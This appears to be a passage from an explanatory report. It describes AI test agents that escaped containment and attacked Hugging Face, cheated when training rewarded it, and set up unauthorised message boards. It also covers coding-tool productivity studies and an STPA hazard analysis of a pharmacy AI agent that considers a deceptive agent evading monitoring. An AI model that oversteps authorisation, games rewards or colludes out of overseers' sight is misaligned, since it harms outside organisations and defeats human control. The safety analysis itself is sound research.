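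OpenAI also could not have prevented the break-in simply by using the production harness, since the test was meant to measure what the models could do without such restraints. Anyone running such a test has to rely on containment and on people ready to stop it. The experiment is more reassuring for customers, who normally get the full set of safeguards. OpenAI has a commercial interest in that conclusion, so an outside group should repeat the measurement.

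### What training had rewarded

The case for blaming the model rests on OpenAI's later review of its training. The research model behind most of the attack had learned in an environment where cheating was sometimes rewarded. One agent had to recreate a program by observing how the original behaved, but it got hold of the original, copied it and received a reward. Another had to set the time on a social media post, which its tools couldn't do. It took control of the machine, changed the time and was also rewarded. OpenAI found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure both increased over the training runs.

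OpenAI had also trained this model for persistence and for working with other agents. Persistence is useful in long tasks, but agents that spent longer reasoning were more likely to end up on the message board. Agents trained with an approved collaboration tool had apparently learned that working together was useful, and some then improvised their own channels. In the training run that OpenAI examined, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly flat, but the more serious kind rose sharply.

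The evidence for what an agent "knew" is the reasoning it wrote down, so any claim about it is an interpretation. That reasoning was often explicit. One agent wrote that the user had authorised only the target server and not Hugging Face's infrastructure. Another justified continuing by writing "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents held back. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it regarded this as social engineering. In all the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried.

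The scoring gave agents little reason to admit defeat. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, which summarises reporting by Fortune, describes an analysis by the computer scientist Brad Knox and two co-authors. They point out that an agent unable to solve its task got the same failing score whether it said so or was caught cheating. Suppose a pass is worth one point, an honest failure nothing, and getting caught costs *c* points. If cheating succeeds with probability *q*, it pays on average when

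*q* > *c*/(1 + *c*)

With no penalty, *c* is zero and any chance of success makes cheating worthwhile, but if the penalty is nine points, cheating has to succeed more than 90% of the time to be worthwhile. A penalty only works if someone detects the cheating, and it can also encourage agents to hide their cheating better. Evaluation scores do not normally change a model, so this incentive would have worked mainly through habits the model learned in training.

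A rise in cheating during training does not prove that the rewards caused it, because the model was also becoming more capable. An experiment by Anthropic, another AI company, gives better evidence that rewards can cause cheating. According to Financiarul, after researchers repeatedly rewarded a model for using known loopholes, it became more willing to break rules in new simulations. In one cybersecurity exercise, it attacked systems outside its task to get the correct answers.

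The two explanations overlap in the training process. OpenAI had accidentally broken some of the training tasks, including the one whose missing file led to the first note on the board. The research model trained while that board existed. Rebuilding the store in July deleted the messages but did not change the model. A fault in the surrounding system had thus changed the model itself, as when user ratings made GPT-4o more flattering.

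OpenAI could separate the two influences by running both models on solvable and impossible tasks, each in the research harness and the production one. Comparing these eight combinations would show whether the research model was more prone to attack than GPT-5.6 Sol under the same conditions. The known shares of 95% and 5% among the attackers cannot show this, because OpenAI has not said how many agents of each kind it launched.

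### Since the break-in

Other laboratories have had similar trouble. Financiarul reports more than 100 incidents in which agents from leading developers left their test environments and attacked outside organisations, including American government websites. Wijk and colleagues mention other companies' agents that also improvised message boards. These reports make it less likely that one badly configured store at OpenAI explains everything. The cause could still lie outside the models, since laboratories may share testing practices as well as training methods.

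On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that inadequate testing and safeguards had let the agents escape. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. As IBTimes UK notes, this does not mean there were 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations.

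One of them concerns the measures that OpenAI promised in August. The company said its new system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate when it already knew what to look for, and people had received the June alert without stopping the run. OpenAI therefore also set a rule that responders should pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. On 20 September, according to the complaint, an agent escaped its sandbox during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened.

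## AI coding tools and what software firms deliver

The cases so far concern harm, but an organisation also affects how much benefit it gets from a model. Software firms are a good place to study this, because their records cover most of the steps between writing code and delivering it. A programmer saves a small set of changes as a *commit* and groups commits into a *pull request*, a request for colleagues to review the changes and *merge* them into the main code. The firm later packages that code as a *release* for its users. AI tools have so far increased output at the early steps much more than at the later ones.

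### Measured speed and felt speed

METR ran a randomised trial of AI coding tools between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers submitted 246 tasks from open-source projects they already worked on, and METR randomly chose the tasks for which they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). According to a blog post by Dubach, the programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster. Their mistake is a reason to distrust surveys that ask staff how much time AI saves them.

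The trial tested the tools of early 2025, and METR began a second one that August with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first. METR (2026) reports that returning programmers took 18% less time on tasks with AI and newcomers took 4% less, but both confidence intervals include no change. METR considers these figures unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and other programmers refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

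METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than it measured, because the tasks programmers didn't submit were the ones where they expected AI to help most. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found some support for this in the same data, where the speedup was 6% overall and 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. However, no reanalysis of this data can measure the speedup on tasks that programmers didn't submit.

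### A company that doubled its pull requests

Task times are a poor guide to what a whole company produces. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses and gives its engineers AI tools without a spending limit. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and its main estimates are based on the 564 developers who were active for at least three months.

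The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that increase may have had causes other than AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, and estimated that output was 1.46 times as high after adoption. About 12% came when a developer started using AI, and the rest built up with use. Two stricter methods put the average effect since adoption at only 14% and 18%, and neither result was statistically significant at the usual level. The researchers argue that these methods understate a gain that grows over time.

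The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the developers do not seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The share of pull requests that merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues call essentially flat, and the share that reversed earlier changes fell slightly.

Reviewing changed much more. The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold.

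| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests before the mandate, there were about 310 at the end. If the percentages in the table apply to these totals, the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

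The steady merge rate is weak evidence that quality held up, because more lenient review could have kept the rate steady even if quality fell. The reversal rate is better evidence, but it counts only faults that someone noticed and undid. The researchers had no data on outages or on defects that customers found, so they conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality.

The company's target also did not account for the reviewers' extra work, much as managers at Duke had overlooked the nurses' repair work. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a wider survey of 239 people, 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review after AI-written ones became common in their projects.

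He and his colleagues regard their case as close to the best that a company could expect. Even there, adopting AI raised output by 44% in code collections created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the latter estimate is statistically uncertain. Newer code may have fewer links to the rest of the product, which would make it more nearly decomposable in Simon's sense, but it also uses more modern programming technology. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 to $856 per developer, and the cost per pull request rose more than tenfold.

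### Releases and downloads

More pull requests are useful only if they lead to software that people use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer who was active on the same date a year earlier. The table gives the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

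| Output | Autocomplete, which suggests code as someone types | Agents that work alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

A third kind of tool, agents that work alone, increased commits by another 34%. The researchers add the effects of all three and report that commits rose by as much as 180%, while releases rose by 30%. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because they could not measure how the agents affected releases. Without these agents, the increase in commits is about 140%, still far more than 30%.

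People may adopt a new tool just when they are about to be busy, which would make any tool look effective. To check this, Demirer and colleagues studied Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software. Its adopters made 23% more commits in the long run, so this bias is unlikely to explain a rise of 109%. The figure for releases is less certain, because it covers only the minority of developers who had published a release shortly before adopting AI. It also varies by tool, with releases rising by 29% among adopters of Claude Code but hardly changing among adopters of OpenAI's Codex.

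The researchers also found that the number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet the apps launched in a given month together received about as many ratings in their first three months as earlier, smaller groups had. The share with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. Downloads of new Android apps were also roughly flat, and downloads of new Chrome extensions continued to fall.

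Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether many of the extra apps are poor or users simply have no more time to discover new ones than before. Their data also leaves out software that companies write for themselves, and some of its value would not appear in download counts.

### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

Computer designers have long known that speeding up one part of a process has a limited effect on the whole. *Amdahl's law*, named after the American computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the size of the effect. If a part takes up a share *p* of the total time and becomes *k* times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

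1 / [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*]

Suppose a release takes ten weeks, three of them spent writing code. If coding becomes three times faster, it takes one week and the release takes eight, which makes the whole process 1.25 times faster. If coding took no time at all, the release would still take seven weeks, about 1.43 times faster than the original ten. Each further speedup in coding also saves less time. Making it three times faster again would save only another two-thirds of a week.

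The other seven weeks go to reviewing code, testing it, coordinating with other teams and deciding what to build. Amdahl's law assumes that this work stays the same, but more code can add to it. Reviewers have more to read, testers have more combinations to try, and teams are more likely to change the same part of the product at the same time. If faster coding added one week of such work, the release would take nine weeks and the speedup would fall from 1.25 times to 1.11 times.

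The law also gives a rough reading of the GitHub results. If the tools made coding 2.4 times as fast and releases 1.3 times as frequent, coding must previously have taken about 40% of the time needed for a release. Even instant coding could then make releases only about 1.65 times as frequent as before the tools. This estimate is only an illustration, because it treats counts of commits and releases as measures of speed.

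Demirer and colleagues use a more flexible model, in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. How far one can replace the other depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. When σ is below one, extra code is a poor replacement for human effort at the next stage. Even unlimited output from one stage can then raise the output of the next by at most a factor of

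(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here θ is the percentage by which a stage's output rises when the previous stage produces 1% more. If σ is one half, this takes the same form as Amdahl's limit for instant coding, 1/(1 − *p*). The researchers chose the values that best fitted the autocomplete results, θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25. These give a limit of about 1.59, so no amount of extra code should raise the number of files changed by more than about 59%.

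Autocomplete raised it by 51%, but agents working alongside developers raised it by 187%. The researchers attribute the difference to agents also doing some of the work at later stages, whereas autocomplete only helps write lines of code. If so, a limit estimated with one generation of tools may not hold for the next.

### Anthropic's account of itself

AI companies report some of the largest gains from their own tools. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, says that the company's model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. It also says that a typical engineer now merges eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that Claude multiplied their output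 by about four, though Anthropic thinks the real figure was somewhat lower.

Anthropic has also assessed how much its models speed up AI research as a whole. It concluded that Claude Opus 5, released in July, "does not cross our threshold for dramatic AI-attributable acceleration". It also said the model was not close to replacing Anthropic's research scientists and engineers.

The code figures and this assessment both come from the company. It has a commercial reason to report large gains, but crossing the threshold could bring extra obligations under its own safety policy. The figures and the assessment can still both be true. By Amdahl's law, making coding eight times faster doubles the speed of the whole process only if coding originally took at least 57% of the time. If coding took 30%, the whole process becomes only 1.36 times faster.

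Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues for a higher figure. He calculates that merging eight times as much code implies that researchers at Anthropic became more than twice as productive. His calculation assumes that each line is as good as before and no wordier. Demirer and colleagues mention that coding agents tend to write wordier code, which is a reason to doubt that assumption. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with him.

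Epoch AI asked AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed, without AI, for each pull request that the main contributors to OpenAI's Codex merged. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of these contributors' working days included more than 24 hours of work by this estimate, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

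### What happened when factories bought electric motors

Amdahl's law applies when the other steps in a process stay the same, but a firm can change those steps. The economic historian Paul David made this point about electricity in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Many of the first factories to use electricity replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts. That saved some fuel but left the work much the same.

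The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings and stop one machine without stopping the rest. Productivity in American manufacturing surged in the 1920s, about four decades after the first public power stations opened. On this view, software firms are using AI but have not yet reorganised their work around it.

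He and colleagues draw a similar comparison with office computers, which raised productivity from the 1970s to the 1990s only where firms also reorganised their work and taught new skills. They see signs of the same process in their own case, where the company took ten months to reach its target, rebuilt its review process around automated tools, and had managers writing code again.

People tell the story of electric motors because the motors succeeded, so it does not show that every technology eventually brings gains. The two main studies also point to different reasons for the delay. In the study by He and colleagues, gains grew as developers used AI more. This suggests that people need time to learn, but the study could not separate learning from improvements in the models. In the study by Demirer and colleagues, the gains of people who took up Claude Code soon after its launch levelled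 off, then rose sharply when Anthropic released a better model in November 2025. This suggests that better models mattered more than practice. If so, reorganising the firm may bring smaller gains than David's account implies.

Better models could also take over more of the reviewing. In the ten-week example, suppose that reviewing takes two of the seven remaining weeks and also becomes three times faster. The release then takes six and two-thirds weeks, which makes the whole process 1.5 times faster instead of 1.25. Anthropic says that human review has become a bottleneck at the company, and it now has Claude read every proposed change. In a test on past work, Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's chat website. This helps if people still look for the other two-thirds. But if the same model writes and checks the code, it may miss the same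 faults both times. A firm can also speed up reviews by checking less, and its pull request figures would look the same.

### Lasting limit or delay?

Before adopting a tool, firms could record how long each stage takes, then track their releases for several years. If coding took 30% of the time, and releases levelled off below 1.43 times their old rate while coding tools kept improving, the other stages would be a lasting limit. A larger gain would mean those stages had also become faster.

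To find out whether reorganising helps, a company could keep some teams on the same model for a year and change how half of them plan, review and test their work. If the reorganised teams released more useful software than the rest, the way the company had been organised would explain part of the delay. If output rose only when teams switched to a new model, the model would be the main constraint.

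To test automated review, a firm has to count the faults that reach customers. It could randomly assign low-risk pull requests to AI review alone or to both AI and human review, then follow both groups for a year. Similar fault rates would suggest that AI can safely review low-risk pull requests alone. A higher rate in the AI-only group would mean that some of the time saved in review was spent later on repairs.

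App stores could investigate why downloads are flat by showing a random selection of new apps more prominently. If people installed those apps and kept using them, the problem would be that too few people had noticed them, and better ways of finding apps might help. If people soon deleted them, faster coding would mostly have produced apps that few people want.

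## A hazard analysis of an AI deployment, step by step

When the software company told its engineers to double their pull requests, it did not allow for the extra work this would give reviewers. It could have spotted the problem beforehand by setting out who checks whose work and how much time they have. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the main proposal for doing this across a whole system. It builds on Leveson's STAMP, but analysts use it before anything has gone wrong. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the work into four steps: define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, find the commands that could be unsafe, and work out why someone or something might give them.

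An invented pharmacy chain illustrates the steps. Patients with long-term conditions use an app to request more of their usual medicine. An AI agent reads each patient's record, recommends approving or refusing the request, and writes a short explanation. A pharmacist reads the explanation, can open the full record, and then confirms or rejects the request. No medicine leaves the pharmacy without this confirmation. The chain buys the agent from a software vendor, which built it on a large AI company's model.

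### Losses and hazards

The chain wants to avoid three losses: injury to a patient, exposure of private health data, and loss of patients' trust. The analyst then lists the hazards that could lead to these losses and inverts each one to get a safety constraint.

| Hazard | Possible losses | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| H1. A patient has a supply of medicine that is wrong for them in kind, dose or amount | Injury, trust | Every supply must suit the patient's current condition |
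| H2. A patient who needs a medicine runs out of it | Injury, trust | No patient may run out while a valid request is waiting |
| H3. Someone without permission can read a patient's record | Privacy, trust | Only people who are treating or serving the patient may read the record |

A second kind of constraint covers what to do if a hazard arises anyway. For example, if a patient has received the wrong supply, the chain must detect the error and contact the patient before the medicine does harm.

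Leveson and Thomas advise against naming a component in a hazard. "The agent makes a mistake" would focus attention on the model and away from staffing or late test results. They also recommend listing at most about seven to ten hazards. Even in this short list, hazards can conflict, because the agent could avoid H1 entirely by refusing every request, which would cause H2.

### Who controls what

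Analysts usually draw the control structure as a diagram with the highest authority at the top, but a table can hold the same information.

| Controller | Commands | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Release a model version; withdraw one | Error reports from vendors |
| Software vendor | Switch the agent to another version; change its instructions | Logs of recommendations; complaints from the chain |
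| Pharmacy management | Set the target for review time; suspend the agent | Review times, number of corrections, patients' complaints |
| Pharmacist | Review a recommendation; confirm the request; reject it | The agent's explanation; the patient's record |
| Agent | Recommend approval; recommend refusal | The request and the record |
| Patient | Take the medicine | Symptoms; the label and the app |

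The table shows two gaps. Neither management nor the pharmacists receive notice when the vendor switches to another model version. Management also learns about injuries only through complaints, so it may never hear about a patient who goes straight to hospital.

The chain cannot give orders to the model provider, but it can require the vendor to announce changes. This gives the chain some control over how new versions reach its pharmacies, and having some control is the usual test for including something in the analysis.

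### Commands that can do harm

In the third step, the analyst checks each command for four ways in which it could lead to a hazard. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, lists them:

- nobody gives the command;
- someone gives it when it does harm;
- it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order;
- it lasts for the wrong length of time, because it stops too soon or continues too long.

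The last type applies only to actions that take time, such as a review. Confirming a request happens in an instant, so the analyst would mark that type as not applicable. The pharmacy's twelve commands give 48 combinations to consider, including these eight.

| Command | How it is unsafe | Example | Resulting constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent recommends approval | Not given | A valid request stays undecided until the tablets run out (H2) | A pharmacist must receive any request still undecided three days before the supply ends |
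| Agent recommends approval | Given when harmful | The agent recommends the usual dose of a blood thinner, although the patient's kidneys now clear the drug more slowly (H1) | The agent must refer a request to a pharmacist if a required test is missing, overdue or out of range |
| Agent recommends approval | Wrong time or order | The recommendation comes before a new hospital result reaches the record (H1) | The agent must flag any test whose result is still due |
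| Pharmacist reviews a recommendation | Stopped too soon | The pharmacist reads the explanation but not the test results (H1) | The pharmacist must see the relevant results before confirming |
| Vendor switches model version | Wrong time or order | The vendor switches before anyone has tried the new version with pharmacists (H1) | The chain must test the agent and the review together before any switch |
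| Management suspends the agent | Not given | The agent keeps running after a series of wrong approvals (H1) | A named manager must suspend it when wrong approvals exceed a set number |
| Management suspends the agent | Kept on too long | The agent stays off, with too few staff to replace it (H2) | Management must have a staffing plan for any suspension |
| Patient takes the medicine | Kept on too long | The patient continues with an old dose that a doctor has since lowered (H1) | The label and the app must show any change in dose |

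*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), which applies STPA to a robot that assists with breast screening, notes that analysts can write such requirements in a form engineers can test. The chain can check whether undecided requests reach a pharmacist three days before a supply ends, but it could not check an instruction to review requests carefully in a similar way.

### Why someone would give an unsafe command

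The fourth step is to find scenarios that explain these unsafe actions. As in the Tempe crash, the reason may be poor feedback or a wrong process model. A correct command can also come too late to have any effect, as when a pharmacist rejects a request after a machine has packed the medicine for delivery.

John Thomas, who wrote the handbook with Leveson, illustrates a wrong process model with a Mars lander (Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*). When the lander's legs unfolded, their vibration produced a signal that looked like touchdown. The computer therefore registered a landing and switched off the engines while the craft was still in the air. The signal was a normal effect of unfolding the legs, but nobody had included it in the software's requirements.

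This step depends most on the analyst's imagination. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) offers a more formal procedure, meant to help new analysts who get stuck and to help reviewers find gaps in a set of scenarios. For a human controller such as the pharmacist, the mammography analysis suggests looking for missing, late or unclear feedback, a mistaken understanding of how the machine behaves, and errors in written procedures.

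### A scenario in which nothing fails

One scenario, with invented figures, can explain why a pharmacist would stop a review too soon even though every part meets its specification. The chain gets 50,000 requests a month, and the agent wrongly recommends approval for 100 of them, or 2 in every 1,000. Its specification allows 5 in every 1,000. Reading an explanation takes a pharmacist 20 seconds. Opening the full record takes another two minutes and always reveals the error.

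At first, pharmacists have 140 seconds for each request, enough to open every record. Management then sets a target of 44 seconds on average, which leaves time to open one record in five (20 + 0.2 × 120 = 44). Pharmacists open the records for the fifth of requests where the agent's explanation expresses doubt. This works fairly well because those requests include 90 of the 100 wrong approvals.

The model provider then releases a new version. It is just as accurate, and its explanations are clearer and sound more confident, as the provider intended. But the explanations no longer show which requests are doubtful. Pharmacists still have time to open one record in five, but they now have to choose those records at random.

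| Wrong approvals that reach patients each month | 140 seconds per request | 44 seconds per request |
|---|---|---|
| Old explanations | 0 | 10 |
| New explanations | 0 | 80 |

In this example, the update alone does no harm and the shorter reviews alone let 10 errors through, but together they let 80 through. A test of the model would find the same 100 errors before and after the update. An audit of the pharmacists would find that they read every explanation, meet the target and open records wherever an explanation expresses doubt.

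After the update, the number of recommendations that pharmacists correct falls from 90 a month to 20 because they are missing more of the model's mistakes. A manager looking at these figures could easily conclude that the new model makes fewer mistakes.

The pharmacists' instructions could have required them to open every record, but that would take 140 seconds per request, which the new target does not allow. Nobody had compared the instructions with the target and the wording of the explanations, and an STPA is meant to prompt that comparison.

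The scenario leads to more precise constraints than an instruction to be careful. The review screen could show the relevant test results, taken directly from the record, above the agent's explanation. The vendor could announce every change of model. Management could mix 50 deliberately wrong recommendations into the month's requests, with a block to stop the medicine from leaving the pharmacy. Pharmacists would catch about 45 of the wrong recommendations with the old explanations and 10 with the new ones, so the problem would show up within a month.

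The nearest support for this scenario is *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026), which studies an imaginary AI laboratory whose staff use a coding agent. It describes two similar problems. First, a new model can change the agent's behaviour overnight while the checks remain suited to the old model. Second, a reviewer who reads the agent's explanation before or alongside its code may look for confirmation of the explanation instead of judging the code independently. Carlucci and colleagues think this would happen even to a careful reviewer with plenty of time. If so, the new explanations could let errors through even without a staffing target. But they inferred both problems from public documents and did not observe reviewers at work.

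### What analysts have tried on AI

The first detailed attempts used simpler systems than today's agents. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, analysed a sepsis warning for premature babies, an algorithm that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use to plan videos. Their nine control diagrams covered both the development and the use of these systems. One common gap was that model builders had no way to send feedback to the people who had collected their data. Rismani and colleagues concluded that STPA needed only a few adaptations, and wrote a guide called PHASE for people without safety training. Four graduate students tried out a draft. The work shows that people can apply STPA to AI, but not that doing so prevents harm.

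Mylius applied STPA to a published plan for protecting an AI company's confidential code from an untrusted AI agent working inside the company. He found possible causes of failure in the software, the staff and the organisation. For example, security staff might detect a problem but lack the authority to stop the work when managers are in a hurry. The plan was a sketch and not meant to be complete, so finding gaps in it is weak evidence for the method. Mylius says that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. He recommends that a company assign one or two people to try STPA on a real system and record the cost and any new hazards they find.

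Carlucci and colleagues combined STPA with two related methods, one of which checks whether a planned system has all the controllers and feedback it needs. Working from laws and the safety policies that AI companies publish, they found about 50 gaps or doubtful points. For example, the documents named someone who could allow wider use of a model before an audit, but nobody with the matching power to restrict it. Such a person may exist inside the companies, but outsiders can't verify that from these documents.

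Erik Hollnagel developed the other method, which involves looking for problems in the ordinary variation of everyday work. It identified the two problems that resemble the pharmacy scenario, and suggested that permissions, alarm settings and review rules could all loosen together because the same pressure for productivity affects them all. This is similar to Rasmussen's drift, but again nobody has checked whether it happens at any particular laboratory.

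### Language models as analysts

STPA takes a lot of work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small system with 20 commands, which can have 80 unsafe control actions (four per command) and 320 scenarios (four per unsafe action). The number of scenarios grows in proportion to the number of commands, at 16 per command, though the paper calls the growth exponential. The pharmacy's twelve commands could produce 192 scenarios.

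Raeisdanaei and colleagues therefore had a language model draft the unsafe actions and scenarios. An engineer still defines the losses and hazards, draws the control structure and rejects bad suggestions. In two earlier evaluations they cite, a language model's output was correct about half the time or less. They report high accuracy for their own tool, which also gives the model the control diagram and the full list of hazards. But they tested it on an example from the *STPA Handbook*, which has been free online since 2018, so the answers may have been in the model's training data.

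Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues have a language model do more of the analysis in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026). Their program creates a space for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action, and the model must fill each one or explain why it does not apply. This prevents the model from skipping a combination. But the model also draws the control structure, and the program creates no spaces for a controller the model leaves out. If the model omitted the pharmacy's management, the analysis would look complete without mentioning the staffing target.

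Using models from five companies, the program found between 45 and 183 unsafe actions per system, though part of that range may reflect the size of the systems. Tetteh and colleagues then analysed the program itself with STPA. They identified hazards such as citing a safety standard that does not exist, writing constraints too vague to test, and keeping no record of which model produced a result. They turned the analysis into rules for the program. Some of these rules raised its average safety score, which measures how the program behaves rather than how many real hazards it finds, from 1.03 to 1.85 on 20 difficult prompts.

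They also report two problems with their own measurements. An early version of the program showed total disagreement between models because the models had used different names for the same controllers. Later, the number of the rules that appeared in the program's analyses seemed to jump, but the increase disappeared when the team repeated the experiment under fixed settings. A firm that uses such a tool would therefore need a person to check the control structure before reading anything based on it.

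### From analysis to safety case

If the chain has to convince a regulator or its own board that the service is safe enough, it could set out its reasons in a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the parts of a safety case as claims, arguments that explain why the claims hold, and evidence such as test results.

Mylius shows how the results of an STPA can supply this structure. The main claim is that the system is safe to use in a certain setting. It rests on claims that the system prevents each loss, and these in turn rest on claims about hazards, unsafe control actions and scenarios. At the bottom is evidence that a safeguard works. One branch of the pharmacy's case might look like this:

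1. The agent and pharmacists together are safe enough for repeat prescriptions at this chain.
2. Patients do not suffer injury from the service.
3. Patients do not receive supplies that are wrong for them (H1).
4. Pharmacists do not confirm a request before seeing the relevant test results.
5. Surer explanations and shorter reviews do not together cause pharmacists to miss errors.
6. As evidence, pharmacists caught at least 45 of 50 deliberately wrong recommendations, using the current model and the current review target.

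The last line also shows when the case expires. Lee and colleagues note that many AI products rely on another company's model, which can change outside the product owner's control. An owner therefore cannot approve one version and assume that the approval still applies after a change. At the pharmacy, a new model version or a new review target would invalidate the evidence for the fifth claim, and the pharmacy chain would have to repeat the test. The links between claims show which tests to repeat.

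A control structure can also prevent confusion about what a safety case covers, such as the DeepMind reviewers' uncertainty about whether "the model" included the tools around it. But anything the analyst leaves out of an STPA will also be missing from a safety case built on it. Rismani and colleagues warn that a poor analysis can give outsiders false assurance or help a company justify an unsafe design. If the vendor wrote the pharmacy's safety case and treated review times as the chain's responsibility, every claim in it could be true even though 80 wrong supplies reached patients each month.

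### Objections to the method

That example also shows how much depends on the analyst. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that different analysts working from the same documents would probably draw different control structures and find different hazards. They see this as normal for such methods, which record the analyst's judgements so that others can challenge them. But readers can easily overlook a controller that the analyst left out. The chain could reduce this risk by having two teams, one of them including pharmacists, work separately and then comparing their diagrams.

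The work involved is less of an obstacle than the number of scenarios suggests. Analysts can start with one loss and add others later. Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects in a service, and fixing these earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. However, John Thomas co-wrote the account of that trial, and it is easier to conclude that an analysis would have prevented an incident when the incident is already known.

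A manager with 48 possible unsafe actions also wants to know which to deal with first, but STPA gives no probabilities. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method for systems that learn by trial and error, describes STPA as a worst-case analysis. A very unlikely action can therefore be listed beside one that happens every day. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking results by how serious the losses are. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank theirs because they had no data on frequency and did not want to suggest false precision.

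That is a good reason not to invent numbers, but a company running a real service can collect them. In the pharmacy example, the scenario shows which number to measure, and the company can measure it using the deliberately wrong recommendations. Management can then see that the combined changes are eight times as bad as the staffing target alone.

Interactions that nobody imagined are a more serious difficulty. Leveson and Thomas describe how rental cars once stopped the ferries in Washington state. The rental company had fitted an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off, so the cars disabled themselves on the moving ferries and nobody could drive them off. Leveson and Thomas use the story to show that a system can fail even when no part is faulty. To foresee this failure, an analyst at the ferry company would have needed to know about the device, and one at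 the rental company would have needed to think of ferries. Checking the four types would prompt an analyst to ask when disabling a car does harm, but would not supply the answer.

Combinations of unsafe actions also make the analysis harder. The scenario in which nothing fails depends on decisions by two different controllers, but the pharmacy's 48 possible unsafe actions form 1,128 pairs, and no team will examine them all in depth. The deliberately wrong recommendations help here too, because they would show that pharmacists were missing errors even if nobody had guessed why.

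The last objection is that an agent may work against the people controlling it. The rental cars had no aims, but a capable agent might look for the one route the analyst missed. Carlucci and colleagues say that Hollnagel's method assumes people and machines are doing their best in imperfect conditions, and that an agent adapting its behaviour to avoid monitoring would break this assumption. STPA does not depend on that assumption in the same way. Mylius's example deliberately includes an untrusted agent, and a worst-case method does not require an estimate of how likely betrayal is.

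Such an agent could still undermine the analysis by corrupting the feedback its controllers rely on. The pharmacist learns about the agent's reasoning mainly from the agent's own explanation. Showing test results directly from the record reduces this dependence, whether the agent is deceptive or merely overconfident, if the agent cannot edit the record. A list of scenarios is less reassuring against an opponent than against accidents, because an opponent can choose a scenario missing from the list. The chain would also need limits that work even if nobody predicts the agent's plan, such as giving the agent no means of releasing medicine.

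### Comparison with older methods

In *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), engineers list each part of a system, the ways it could fail and what would follow. Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison they know of, STPA found all the causes that FMEA-type methods and other traditional techniques found, and many more, and cost much less. In some comparisons, the analysts did not know that an accident had already happened, and only those using STPA found its cause. According to slides hosted by INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, a difference is expected because FMEA starts from failures, while STPA also covers dangerous situations in which nothing fails.

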